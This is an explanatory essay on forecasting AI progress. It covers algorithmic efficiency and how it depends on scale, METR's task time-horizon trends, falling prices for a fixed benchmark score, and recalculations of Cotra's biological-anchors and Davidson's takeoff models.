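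The same reasoning applies to legal limits on training compute. Using the first version's totals, Forethought compares a 21,400-fold efficiency gain along the rising compute frontier with a 155-fold gain at a constant 10¹⁸ FLOP, or about half as many doublings. A cap on the size of training runs might therefore hold back capabilities for longer than one would expect from a 3× annual improvement. However, Forethought warns that progress at a higher fixed level of compute could be faster than in the past, because some methods only become useful at that level.

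### Why the reference method matters

Scale dependence also means that the same models can have different rates of algorithmic progress, depending on the baseline they are compared with. Gundlach and colleagues imagine a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the one before. The models' efficiency relative to LSTMs grows by 63% every year, but it doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because the models are always twice as efficient as those.

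Both rates are correct. The first describes how much extra compute someone still using LSTMs would need, and the second describes how much better the newest models are than what most developers already had. If every improvement cut the compute needed by the same factor at every scale, the choice of reference would not affect the growth rate, because changing it would multiply every gain in the series by the same constant.

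A forecaster should therefore measure efficiency relative to the methods that the compute requirement assumes. Suppose the requirement is 10³⁰ FLOP with 2020 methods. The best language models of 2020 were already transformers, so the forecaster should not count the transformer's 352-fold gain over LSTMs. Gains from the Chinchilla rule, mixture-of-experts designs, better data and post-training still count.

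Scale dependence is also much weaker among transformers. The slope was 0.089 for the transformer with older components and 0.093 for the modern one. At those slopes, growing compute 5× a year would add only about 7% a year to the modern version's advantage. The switch from LSTMs may have made past progress depend heavily on scale, and that pattern will continue over the next few years only if newer improvements also depend on scale.

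### Compute for experiments

Algorithmic progress could still depend on compute through the experiments that lead to new methods. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this second link. They assume that more compute for experiments speeds up discovery and that ideas get harder to find as methods improve. After a short adjustment, the model settles at

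growth rate of efficiency = (λ ÷ β) × growth rate of experimental compute

where λ is the benefit of extra compute for research and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rates are logarithmic, so if compute takes twice as long to double, efficiency does too.

Whitfill and colleagues applied their model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows around 2028. In the model, AI then reaches a one-month time horizon, at 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. The delay depends on the assumption that only compute for experiments limits discovery. If researchers' work also matters, and their number keeps growing, efficiency gains slow less. AI systems that do research could have the same effect, so Whitfill and colleagues say their model applies only until such systems can speed up progress without more compute.

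Their model still assumes the first condition, that a method saves the same factor of compute at every scale. To check this, they compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with training compute at a similar rate in both, as the condition requires. This is consistent with Gundlach's result, since both families are recent transformers and Gundlach's team also found little difference in slope between transformers.

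### How much weight the experiments can bear

The LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so estimating the gain at 1.3×10²² FLOP requires extrapolating about five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues tested how sensitive the result is to this extrapolation by varying the difference between the two slopes by 25%. With the curves fixed at their measured values for 10¹⁶ FLOP, the total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain, so their large share is more reliable than the total of 3,360×. That share could still be wrong if LSTMs would scale better with more careful tuning, which few researchers have attempted.

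The experiments also leave out improvements in data. Patel and Han found that, at 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data had improved efficiency 12-fold since 2019 and better models only 3.7-fold. If data contributed that much at larger scales, it could more than account for the missing factor of 6.5. But Patel and Han note that careful data selection may matter less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the data helped small training runs and eventually hurt large ones. Some gains may therefore shrink with scale, which would make effective compute grow more slowly than the product of the two rates.

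Post-training is missing too, and it may depend on scale more than pre-training does. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for correct solutions, so it can't teach much to a model that almost never finds one. Forethought therefore expects the benefits of reinforcement learning to grow with scale, but it found no study that measures how they change with compute.

Recent models pose the most direct challenge. In February 2026, Epoch AI noted in its newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. If progress came mainly from running known methods at larger scales, progress should have slowed. Better data is a more natural explanation, because developers can improve data without a larger training run. However, compute estimates for recent closed models are scarce, so training compute may have grown faster than it appeared.

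The evidence is strong enough to reject full independence as a default, but too weak to give a precise correction. A forecaster can instead calculate how much the assumption matters, starting with compute growing 5× a year and efficiency 3×, then reducing compute growth to 2.24×.

| What happens to efficiency growth | Growth in effective compute | Years to a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 3× a year | 6.7× | 7.3 |
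| The part that came from scale (1.97×) slows, and the rest (1.53×) continues | 4.8× | 8.8 |
| All of it slows in proportion to compute | 3.9× | 10.2 |

Without the slowdown, the same increase takes 5.1 years. The middle row probably overstates the effect of scale for transformers, whose slopes differ little. However, it also assumes that slower compute growth does not affect new discoveries. The first row is the least likely unless something other than compute, such as AI systems doing research, keeps efficiency growing at its old rate.

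## Capability measures: task length, the price of a fixed result and index scores

Some forecasters avoid the problem of combining compute and algorithms by extrapolating what AI systems can do. Measures of capability already reflect better chips, larger budgets, better data and better methods, in whatever proportions developers combined them. The main measures are the length of tasks that systems can complete (the time horizon), the price of reaching a fixed test score, and indexes that merge many tests into one number.

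A forecast of this kind still needs a target, but disagreements about the target matter less than in compute forecasts, where estimates of the requirement differ by many orders of magnitude. Suppose one forecaster thinks AI will transform software work when its time horizon reaches a working month, or 167 hours, and another thinks it will take a working year, or about 2,000 hours. Their targets are 3.6 doublings apart, or about two years at seven months per doubling. However, such a forecast does not explain the trend, and the forecaster has to trust that the test tasks resemble the work that matters.

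### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, attempt the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses an estimate.
2. An AI agent attempts each task several times, and METR records how often it succeeds.
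3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's success rate to task length.
4. METR fits a straight line to the logarithm of the leading models' time horizons against their release dates. The slope gives the doubling time.

The curve in the third step is

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is one half. The 80% time horizon is h × (1 ÷ 4)^(1 ÷ β), which can be much shorter. If β is 0.6, a model with a 50% time horizon of 12 hours has an 80% time horizon of only about 70 minutes.

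The time horizon describes how hard a task is for people, not how long the AI works on it. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, so an agent doesn't necessarily have a 50% chance on each one. METR put GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours and 17 minutes. GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks about that long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

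### One trend, several doubling times

Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that task length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In early 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which increased the total number of test tasks from 170 to 228 and the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Annual factor, new tasks |
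|---|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6× |
| Since 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) | 6.9× |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17× |

METR did not retest the models from before 2023, so the new figure in the top row combines old and new measurements. In the other rows, most of the difference between the columns comes from the change of tasks. Two versions of GPT-4 scored 35% and 57% lower on the new tasks, while GPT-5 scored 55% higher, so the line through them became steeper. METR considers the new tasks better but acknowledges that they measure a slightly different quantity.

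The choice of period matters more than the choice of tasks. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, August 2025) put the doubling time for task length at about 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The newest figure comes from METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that task length doubles about every 3.6 months.

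A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is within METR's interval of 107 to 161 days for models since 2023. The evidence therefore best supports a doubling time of roughly four months for recent models. The 89-day figure is based on fewer models, and METR published no interval for it.

### Cotra's prediction for 2026

The difference between a doubling time of seven months and one of four can make a forecast badly wrong within a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reviews a prediction that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, made on January 14, 2026. The longest measured time horizon was then about five hours, for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra raised this to 24 hours in case progress had accelerated, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40.

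In February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, and METR measured its time horizon at about 12 hours. That was one doubling short of Cotra's median guess for the end of the year, with ten months left. Cotra raised the guess to more than 100 hours.

The table shows the forecast for the end of December 2026, recalculated from each starting point. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 in Time Horizon 1.1 was 320 minutes, or 5.3 hours.

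| Doubling time | Starting from 5.3 hours in November 2025 | Starting from 12 hours in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 19 hours | 36 hours |
| 4.3 months (131 days) | 43 hours | 71 hours |
| 2.9 months (89 days) | 120 hours | 170 hours |

Cotra's median of 24 hours corresponds to a doubling every six months. If the best models could do a working week's task by November, they had reached about 40 hours, Cotra's 80th percentile. Extrapolating from Opus 4.5 gives 37 hours for that month with a 4.3-month doubling time and 17 hours with a seven-month one. The 37-hour forecast is a looser match for the 40 hours than it appears, because METR had changed the tasks again. Starting from Opus 4.6 instead of Opus 4.5 nearly doubles the forecast at the seven-month rate, although the two models came out less than three months apart.

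### Why long time horizons are uncertain

When METR added a result for Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. No task was longer than 30 hours. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. For Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Understanding AI reported that David Rein of METR had publicly called the result "extremely noisy".

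Results near the limit of the test also depend on how researchers analyze them. A METR note from March 2026 tried several reasonable alternatives, and most of them lowered the estimate for Opus 4.6:

- Leaving out the tasks that METR has published reduces it from 12 hours to about 7.
- Other curves reduce it by up to 35%.
- Correcting for errors in task length might reduce it by about 30%, though the correction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. METR found that 80% of its estimated lengths were within a factor of four of the true length. The longest tasks in such data are probably shorter than they appear.
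- Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success reduces it to 9 hours, even though this improves the model's record. Occasional failures on very easy tasks force the fitted curve to slope gently, which stretches its upper end.

The doubling time is more reliable than the time horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the data, allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the time horizons by a factor of 2.3. Multiplying every time horizon by the same factor moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. At 131 days per doubling, a factor of 2.3 changes the date of reaching a target by about five months.

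ErnestScribbler could not test for one bias that might affect the slope. If METR gave the hardest tasks to the most skilled people, those tasks would take an ordinary professional longer than METR recorded. METR would then have underestimated the newest models' time horizons, and the true growth rate would be higher than the measured one.

### The AI Futures Model

The forecasting group AI Futures Project published the AI Futures Model in December 2025. The model projects effective compute, converts this into a time horizon, and estimates when the time horizon will be long enough for an "Automated Coder", an AI that could take over all of a leading developer's programming. Automated programming then speeds up research, which makes effective compute grow faster. A slowdown in compute delays the projected arrival of the Automated Coder, so the model avoids the main weakness of extrapolating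 task length alone.

With one creator's median settings, the forecast starts with the time horizon doubling every 5.5 months, more slowly than METR's recent trend, and with AI speeding up software research by only about 10%.

The model also lets each doubling be easier or harder than the one before, which has a large effect. Ten doublings would raise a time horizon of five hours to about two and a half working years. If effective compute grows steadily and every doubling takes 5.5 months, the ten take 55 months. If the first takes 5.5 months and each later one takes 10% longer than the last, they take 88 months. If each instead takes 10% less time than the last, ten take 36 months, and an infinite number would take 55 months in total.

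METR compared curves on early data, from models released up to March 2025, and steady exponential growth fitted much better than either a straight line or a curve that rises to infinity at a fixed date. Faster-than-exponential growth is still plausible, because a person who can manage a one-year project may not need many new skills for a two-year project.

### Whether the recent pace is temporary

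Critics of the model argued that it might be extrapolating a temporary burst, because developers had begun to use much more reinforcement learning, starting from a very small amount. If reinforcement learning takes up 1% of an AI model's training compute, increasing it 50-fold raises the total by only about half, but a second 50-fold increase multiplies the total by 17. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated in October 2025 that developers had already scaled up reinforcement learning about a millionfold while at most doubling the cost of training, and pointed out that they could not afford to do it again. One forecaster therefore expected the doubling time to begin lengthening in 2026 and return to seven months in 2027.

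The argument about costs is sound, but the slowdown had not appeared by November 2026. If the 3.6-month figure is right, growth was still about as fast as in 2024 and 2025. There is also some evidence that AI doing research has become a new source of progress. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's finding that capabilities at Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half (interval roughly 1.3× to 3×). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research.

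Outsiders cannot fully check that conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The conclusion also concerns only one company, which may have been catching up with competitors as well as advancing the frontier. It weakens the case for a return to a seven-month doubling time in 2027, but it doesn't establish that the faster pace will last.

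### Test tasks and real work

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers a computer can check. The people who set the times had little background knowledge of each project, so a two-hour task is one that a new employee could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need much less time. METR expects time horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work.

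*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) tries to measure the gap with data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. At 80% reliability, time horizons extrapolated from METR's tests were 33 times as long as those for real work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. The extrapolated horizons came from converting models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not from direct measurement by METR, so some of the gap may be an error in the conversion.

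A gap of 33× is five doublings. If the time horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, as it does on test tasks, it would lag by about a year and a half, which is a modest correction. But Naam also found that between June and October 2026, OpenAI's internal time horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations. A growing gap would mean that a 3.6-month doubling time is too short for real work, although four months is a brief period to judge from.

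Other tests show that high scores can overstate usefulness. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two with the highest scores on its index.

### The price of a fixed result

Another way to track results is to choose a test score and see how fast the price of reaching it falls. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, calculated what it cost to run whole benchmarks between April 2024 and October 2025. They multiplied the tokens each model used by the lowest available price per token, then fitted

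ln(price) = a + b × ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) + c × time

Here c is the yearly change in price for a given score, so the price falls by a factor of e^(−c) each year. The formula transforms the score because a benchmark result cannot exceed 100%.

For models with the best combinations of price and score, prices fell 5× to 10× a year on difficult science questions and competition mathematics, halving every 3.6 to 5.2 months. The average fall was similar on a software engineering benchmark, but with only 21 data points, the result was also consistent with no fall.

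Prices can fall because suppliers accept smaller profits, so Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at models with freely available weights. Any company can run these models, and competition should keep their price close to the cost of the hardware. The researchers divided the fall in price by an assumed 30% yearly improvement in chip price-performance and attributed the remainder, about 3× a year, to algorithms. Epoch AI's newer figure of 49% would reduce this to about 2.6×. Both numbers describe the computation needed to run a model, so their similarity to the 3× estimate for training does not confirm that estimate.

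The rate also depends heavily on the score. The price of reaching the highest range of science scores fell 31× a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell only 1.7×. Epoch AI's estimates vary even more, from 9× to 900× a year depending on the level of performance. At 900×, the price halves every 37 days.

Gundlach and colleagues give several reasons why their estimates are lower than similar earlier ones. Their data start later, so they miss the first rapid price cuts, and they include more models. They also measure the cost of running a whole benchmark, while the earlier work measured the price per token. A reasoning model that costs half as much per token but uses five times as many tokens costs two and a half times as much to run on the benchmark.

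Falling prices help predict when AI will be cheap enough to use for work it can already do. If an AI system does a job for $1,000 that a person does for $50, its price has to fall 20-fold to match. That takes 1.3 years if prices fall 10× a year, 1.9 years at 5×, and 5.6 years at 1.7×. But the trend can't be used to predict when AI will first manage a harder job. The cost of running the benchmarks stayed level or rose over the same period, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

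### Capacity to run agents

The amount of work AI does also depends on how many copies can run at once. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run agents was growing 4.6× per year, which corresponds to a doubling time of 5.5 months, and that 8-bit computing capacity was growing 2.6× per year, which corresponds to 8.7 months.

The two diverge because running an agent takes memory reads as well as arithmetic. To produce each token, a chip has to read the model's parameters and the stored record of the task so far from memory. A chip with faster memory can therefore serve more agents at the same peak arithmetic speed. By the Inference Performance Index, which Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists among its November reports, a unit of computing capacity could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

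Multiplying the 3× annual gain in algorithms by the growth in computing capacity alone suggests that the number of agents at a fixed level of ability grows about 8× a year. This is a safer estimate than the 14× from multiplying 3× by 4.6×, which probably counts some improvements twice. Gundlach and colleagues removed only the growth in arithmetic speed per dollar, so any savings from better memory would remain in their 3×.

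Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the world's capacity to produce them. Epoch AI estimates that the value of coding-agent use among OpenAI's researchers was recently doubling roughly every month. If supply stays short, the price of a fixed result could stop falling for a while even as models and chips keep improving.

### Index scores and the choice of scale

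The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in a straight line, by 14 points a year. This appears to contradict METR's trend, in which the time horizons of many of the same models have grown exponentially. For models without reasoning, Epoch AI gives a rate of 6 ECI points a year.

The index uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which assumes that a model's result on a benchmark depends on the difference between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

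expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the predictions unchanged, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports a score of 166 for GPT-6 Astra. At 14 points a year, 166 would take about 12 years to double. If Epoch AI had set the zero point 100 points higher, the same model would score 66 and its score would double in less than five years. Neither number says anything about progress in AI.

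METR's curve has the same mathematical form. It can be rewritten as

probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

METR uses the logarithm of the time horizon in place of capability and the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty. On this scale, METR's trend is also a straight line. It becomes exponential when METR converts the logarithm back into hours. Hours have a natural zero, so it makes sense to say that one task is twice as long as another.

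The table shows one steady trend on each scale. It starts from GPT-6 Astra's ECI score and a time horizon of 40 hours, and assumes that the score rises 14 points a year and the time horizon doubles every 3.6 months.

| Year | ECI | Time horizon | Logarithm of time horizon (base 2, in hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 152 | 4 hours | 2.0 |
| 2026 | 166 | 40 hours | 5.3 |
| 2027 | 180 | 400 hours | 8.6 |

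The time horizon doubles with every 4.2 or so ECI points. A forecaster could therefore turn the index into an exponential by calculating 2^(ECI ÷ 4.2), or turn task length into a straight line by taking its logarithm. Neither conversion would change the forecast date if the target were converted too. For example, a time horizon of 400 hours and an ECI of 180 would be reached on the same date.

However, the conversion may not be the same at every level. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalyzed METR's 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

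The uneven scale could explain part of the acceleration since 2024. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, had a time horizon of about 5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had one of about an hour. The time horizon doubled about every 2.5 months over those nine months, and most of the increase fell in the range where longer tasks were barely harder. But growth was still fast over the next nine months, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, when the time horizon doubled about every 3.7 months. The uneven scale therefore can't account for all of the acceleration.

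The scale may also become less meaningful for very long tasks. Cotra points out that people can rarely divide a one-hour debugging task between them, but they almost always divide a project that takes years of work. If a year-long project is mostly a collection of tasks that each take a week or two, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might manage projects of almost any length. Their time horizon would then rise sharply without a similar increase in ability.

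One of Cotra's colleagues suggested measuring tasks by how long they would take a large team instead of one person working alone. The two times are similar for tasks of up to about 20 hours but could differ widely for longer ones. A project that takes one person 2,000 hours might take a well-organized team 200. An AI that could complete it would be 5.6 doublings past a 40-hour time horizon if measured by one person's time, but 2.3 if measured by the team's. At 3.6 months per doubling, a forecaster would expect that AI in about 20 months using the one-person measure and about 8 months using the team measure.

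## Compute-based forecasts recalculated with measured growth rates

The best-known forecast to use training compute is Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020). Cotra estimated how much compute it would take to train a "transformative" model with 2020 methods, then calculated when a developer could afford that much. A model is transformative if many copies of it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. Researchers have since measured most of the growth rates she had to guess, and other forecasters have rerun the calculation with the new figures.

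### How Cotra estimated the compute requirement

Cotra used the human brain as a guide, because it is the only known example of general intelligence. Her main method has four steps:

1. The brain performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Cotra assumed that a model built with 2020 methods would need ten times as much, or 10¹⁶.
2. The neural networks of 2020 had a fairly stable ratio of computation to parameters. At that ratio, the model would have about 3×10¹⁴ parameters.
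3. Larger models need more training examples. Cotra estimated that the number of examples grows as the number of parameters to the power 0.8, which gives about 10¹³ examples.
4. Each example takes up some of the model's time. Cotra called this the horizon length, and it is roughly how long the model has to act before anyone can tell whether it did well.

The compute requirement is then

training compute = FLOP per second × seconds per example × number of examples

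At one second per example, this is 10¹⁶ × 1 × 10¹³ = 10²⁹ FLOP. Cotra considered horizon lengths from one second to 10⁹ seconds, or 32 years, and called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. It differs from METR's time horizon. A language model learns from every token it predicts, so its horizon length in training can be about a second even though it may complete tasks that take a person hours.

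Cotra split this method into three ranges of horizon length and added three other comparisons with biology.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median requirement, FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs by age 32, adjusted upward | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | An example takes up to 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | The model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 3×10³³ | 10% |
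| Medium horizon | An example takes 17 minutes to 12 days | 3×10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | An example takes 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all animal brains performed during evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | Training takes even more | – | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgment. Added from the top down, they pass 50% midway through the medium-horizon anchor, so the overall median is near 3×10³⁴ FLOP. The evolution figure assumes that the average ancestor had the nervous system of a tiny worm, and that all ancestors together performed 10²⁵ FLOP every second for 10¹⁶ seconds.

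Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole method because he did not trust the anchors and expected researchers to find new techniques that would make such estimates irrelevant. *Biological Anchors* (Alexander, 2022), a review of the debate, reports that he expected AI earlier than Cotra did and had given even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Holden Karnofsky, then one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique targeted assumptions Cotra had not made, such as that her compute estimates settled the date of transformative AI. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky defended a more modest use of the method.

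Karnofsky's defense is reasonable, because training one enormous model is an expensive way to build AI and someone might find a cheaper one. But a loose bound with a median of 2052 doesn't help much in deciding whether to prepare for AI by 2030 or by 2050, and Cotra did adopt the forecasting model's median as her own.

### What Cotra expected to grow

Three trends, including the price of computation and spending on the largest training run, determine when a developer can afford the required computation. Cotra expected the price to halve every 2.5 years. She expected spending to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of 1% of the largest economy's output.

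The third trend, algorithmic efficiency, had the least research behind it. Cotra started from Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed to match AlexNet had halved every 16 months. She also had a summary of an older study, which suggested a halving time of 13 to 36 months. Both covered narrow tasks with clear scores that many researchers were trying to improve, so she expected slower progress toward a transformative model, which might also depend on solving several separate problems. She lengthened the halving time to between 2 and 3.5 years, depending on the anchor, and capped the total gain by 2100 at 100-fold to 100,000-fold. The longer halving times lowered the annual efficiency gain from 1.68× to between 1.22× and 1.41×.

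Cotra acknowledged that this input was weak. "I have done very little research into algorithmic progress trends," she wrote, in a passage that *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026) quotes at length. She added that she had spent less time on these trends than on any other main part of the model.

The table shows what her assumptions imply for the medium-horizon anchor. It starts from AlphaStar, a DeepMind system that plays the video game StarCraft II. Training AlphaStar took about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million.

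| Source of growth | Assumption | Growth, 2020–2050 | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price of computation | Halves every 2.5 years | 4,100× | 3.6 |
| Spending on the largest run | Rises from $1 million to 1% of US output, about $500 billion | 500,000× | 5.7 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | Doubles every 2 years, up to the cap | 1,000× | 3.0 |
| Total | | 2×10¹² | 12.3 |

The largest run in 2050 would then be equivalent to about 2×10³⁵ FLOP with 2020 methods, seven times the medium-horizon median. The actual model slows each trend gradually as it nears its cap, so its total is somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* gives resulting probabilities of about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100.

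The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that the forecast amounts to assuming Moore's law will continue, because enough cheap computation will eventually meet any requirement. Alexander replied that continued hardware progress is only one of many background assumptions. The breakdown suggests that Nostalgebraist's objection is much stronger against the model's probabilities for the second half of the century than against those for the 2030s. Cheaper computation supplies less than a third of the growth until 2050. But spending reaches its limit in the early 2040s, and efficiency does so at about the same time, so almost all later growth has to come from falling prices.

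### Different inputs in the same model

Some critics suspect that forecasters adjust such inputs until the date looks acceptable. In an exchange in Alexander's 2022 review, Yudkowsky predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AI 30 years away.

The model produces very different dates when different people choose its inputs. In *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, Hadshar reran it with Cotra's compute requirements but replaced the growth trends with predictions from a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament. The participants included superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

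| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Halving time of computation prices | 2.5 years | 4.1 years |
| Doubling time of spending on the largest run | 2.5 years | 8.4 years |
| Cost of the largest run | $1 billion in 2025 | $35 million in 2024 |
| Halving time of compute requirements | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years |
| Median date for transformative AI | 2050 | About 2090 |

Spending made the most difference. In the other direction, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo recalls replacing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet with his own estimate and getting a median around 2030. He agrees that people tend to fit models to their intuitions, but says working with this one changed his intuitions.

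The suspicion matters less for inputs that anyone can check later. By 2023, Epoch AI's estimate for the most expensive training run already exceeded the superforecasters' figure for 2024. Cotra's 2020 assumptions were much more accurate on total compute. AlphaStar's cost implies 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar. Two halvings in price would raise that to 4×10¹⁷ by 2025, so $1 billion would buy 4×10²⁶ FLOP. Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶. The total was nearly right because two errors offset each other. The run cost about $400 million, less than half what Cotra had expected, but each dollar bought three times as much computation.

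No similar check exists for the compute requirement. A forecaster who wanted a particular date could get it by shifting weight between anchors, and nobody could prove the new weights wrong.

### Cotra's revision to 2040

*Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) moved Cotra's median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 35% by 2036. The most important changes were to her estimate of the compute required, not to the growth rates.

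Cotra originally pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought it would be enough to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could quickly develop the remaining abilities. For example, if human researchers needed ten more years to build an AI scientist, AI that made them ten times as fast would reduce that to one year. She had also expected a transformative model to need practice at learning hard new skills from scratch, which requires long training examples. An AI that mainly writes and tests code might not need to be able to learn that way.

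Both changes favor the short-horizon anchor. Its median requirement is 3.5 orders of magnitude lower than the medium-horizon anchor's. That difference corresponds to about nine years at the growth rates Cotra assumed for the years after 2025, which is close to the size of her revision.

Unlike the other findings, the Chinchilla rule made the forecast date later. At its usual ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter, Cotra's model would need 6×10¹⁵ examples, several hundred times her original estimate. The date moves later because Cotra fixed the size of the model by comparison with the brain, then asked how much data a model of that size should have. A reader objected that finding a more efficient way to train models should not delay the forecast. A forecaster who fixed the level of performance instead would have moved the date earlier.

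### What Davidson's model added

In Cotra's model, AI does not affect the speed of AI research until transformative AI arrives. Tom Davidson's 2023 report for Open Philanthropy removed that assumption. It tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and lets partial automation speed up work on both hardware and algorithms.

Davidson's central quantity is the gap between AI that could automate 20% of these tasks and AI that could automate all of them. His best guess was four orders of magnitude of effective compute, though he thought anything from one to eight was plausible. In a simple version of his model with no help from AI, effective compute grows by about 0.5 orders of magnitude a year, so the gap takes eight years to cross. More careful modeling of investment and its bottlenecks lengthens this to about 12 years, and adding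 automation shortens it to about five. The median over many simulations with varied inputs is about three years.

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (Davidson, 2023) estimates that by the time AI can automate 20% of tasks in the whole economy, it will automate 20% to 40% of the cognitive tasks in AI research, making that research 1.3 to 1.8 times as fast. If the difficulty of full automation is held fixed, a wider gap between it and the difficulty of 20% automation makes full automation arrive sooner, because AI that is useful for research arrives earlier and has longer to help.

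With the same distribution of compute requirements, the median date was 2043 in Davidson's model and 2053 in Cotra's. Automation was only one cause of the ten-year difference. Davidson also allowed higher maximum spending on a training run and considered that developers might automate all tasks sooner by using many weaker AI systems together.

In February 2026 Alexander wrote that AI's contribution to its own improvement had barely begun to have an effect. METR's later assessment of Anthropic suggests that it is now having one. If Anthropic is typical, forecasts that leave out this feedback give dates that are too late.

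### The 2025 update

In 2025 John Crox reran Davidson's model with Epoch AI's measurements and a new estimate of what existing AI could do. Crox made each change separately, then made both together.

| Inputs | Full economic automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Revised starting point | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, averaged over scenarios that include slower later growth | 2030 |

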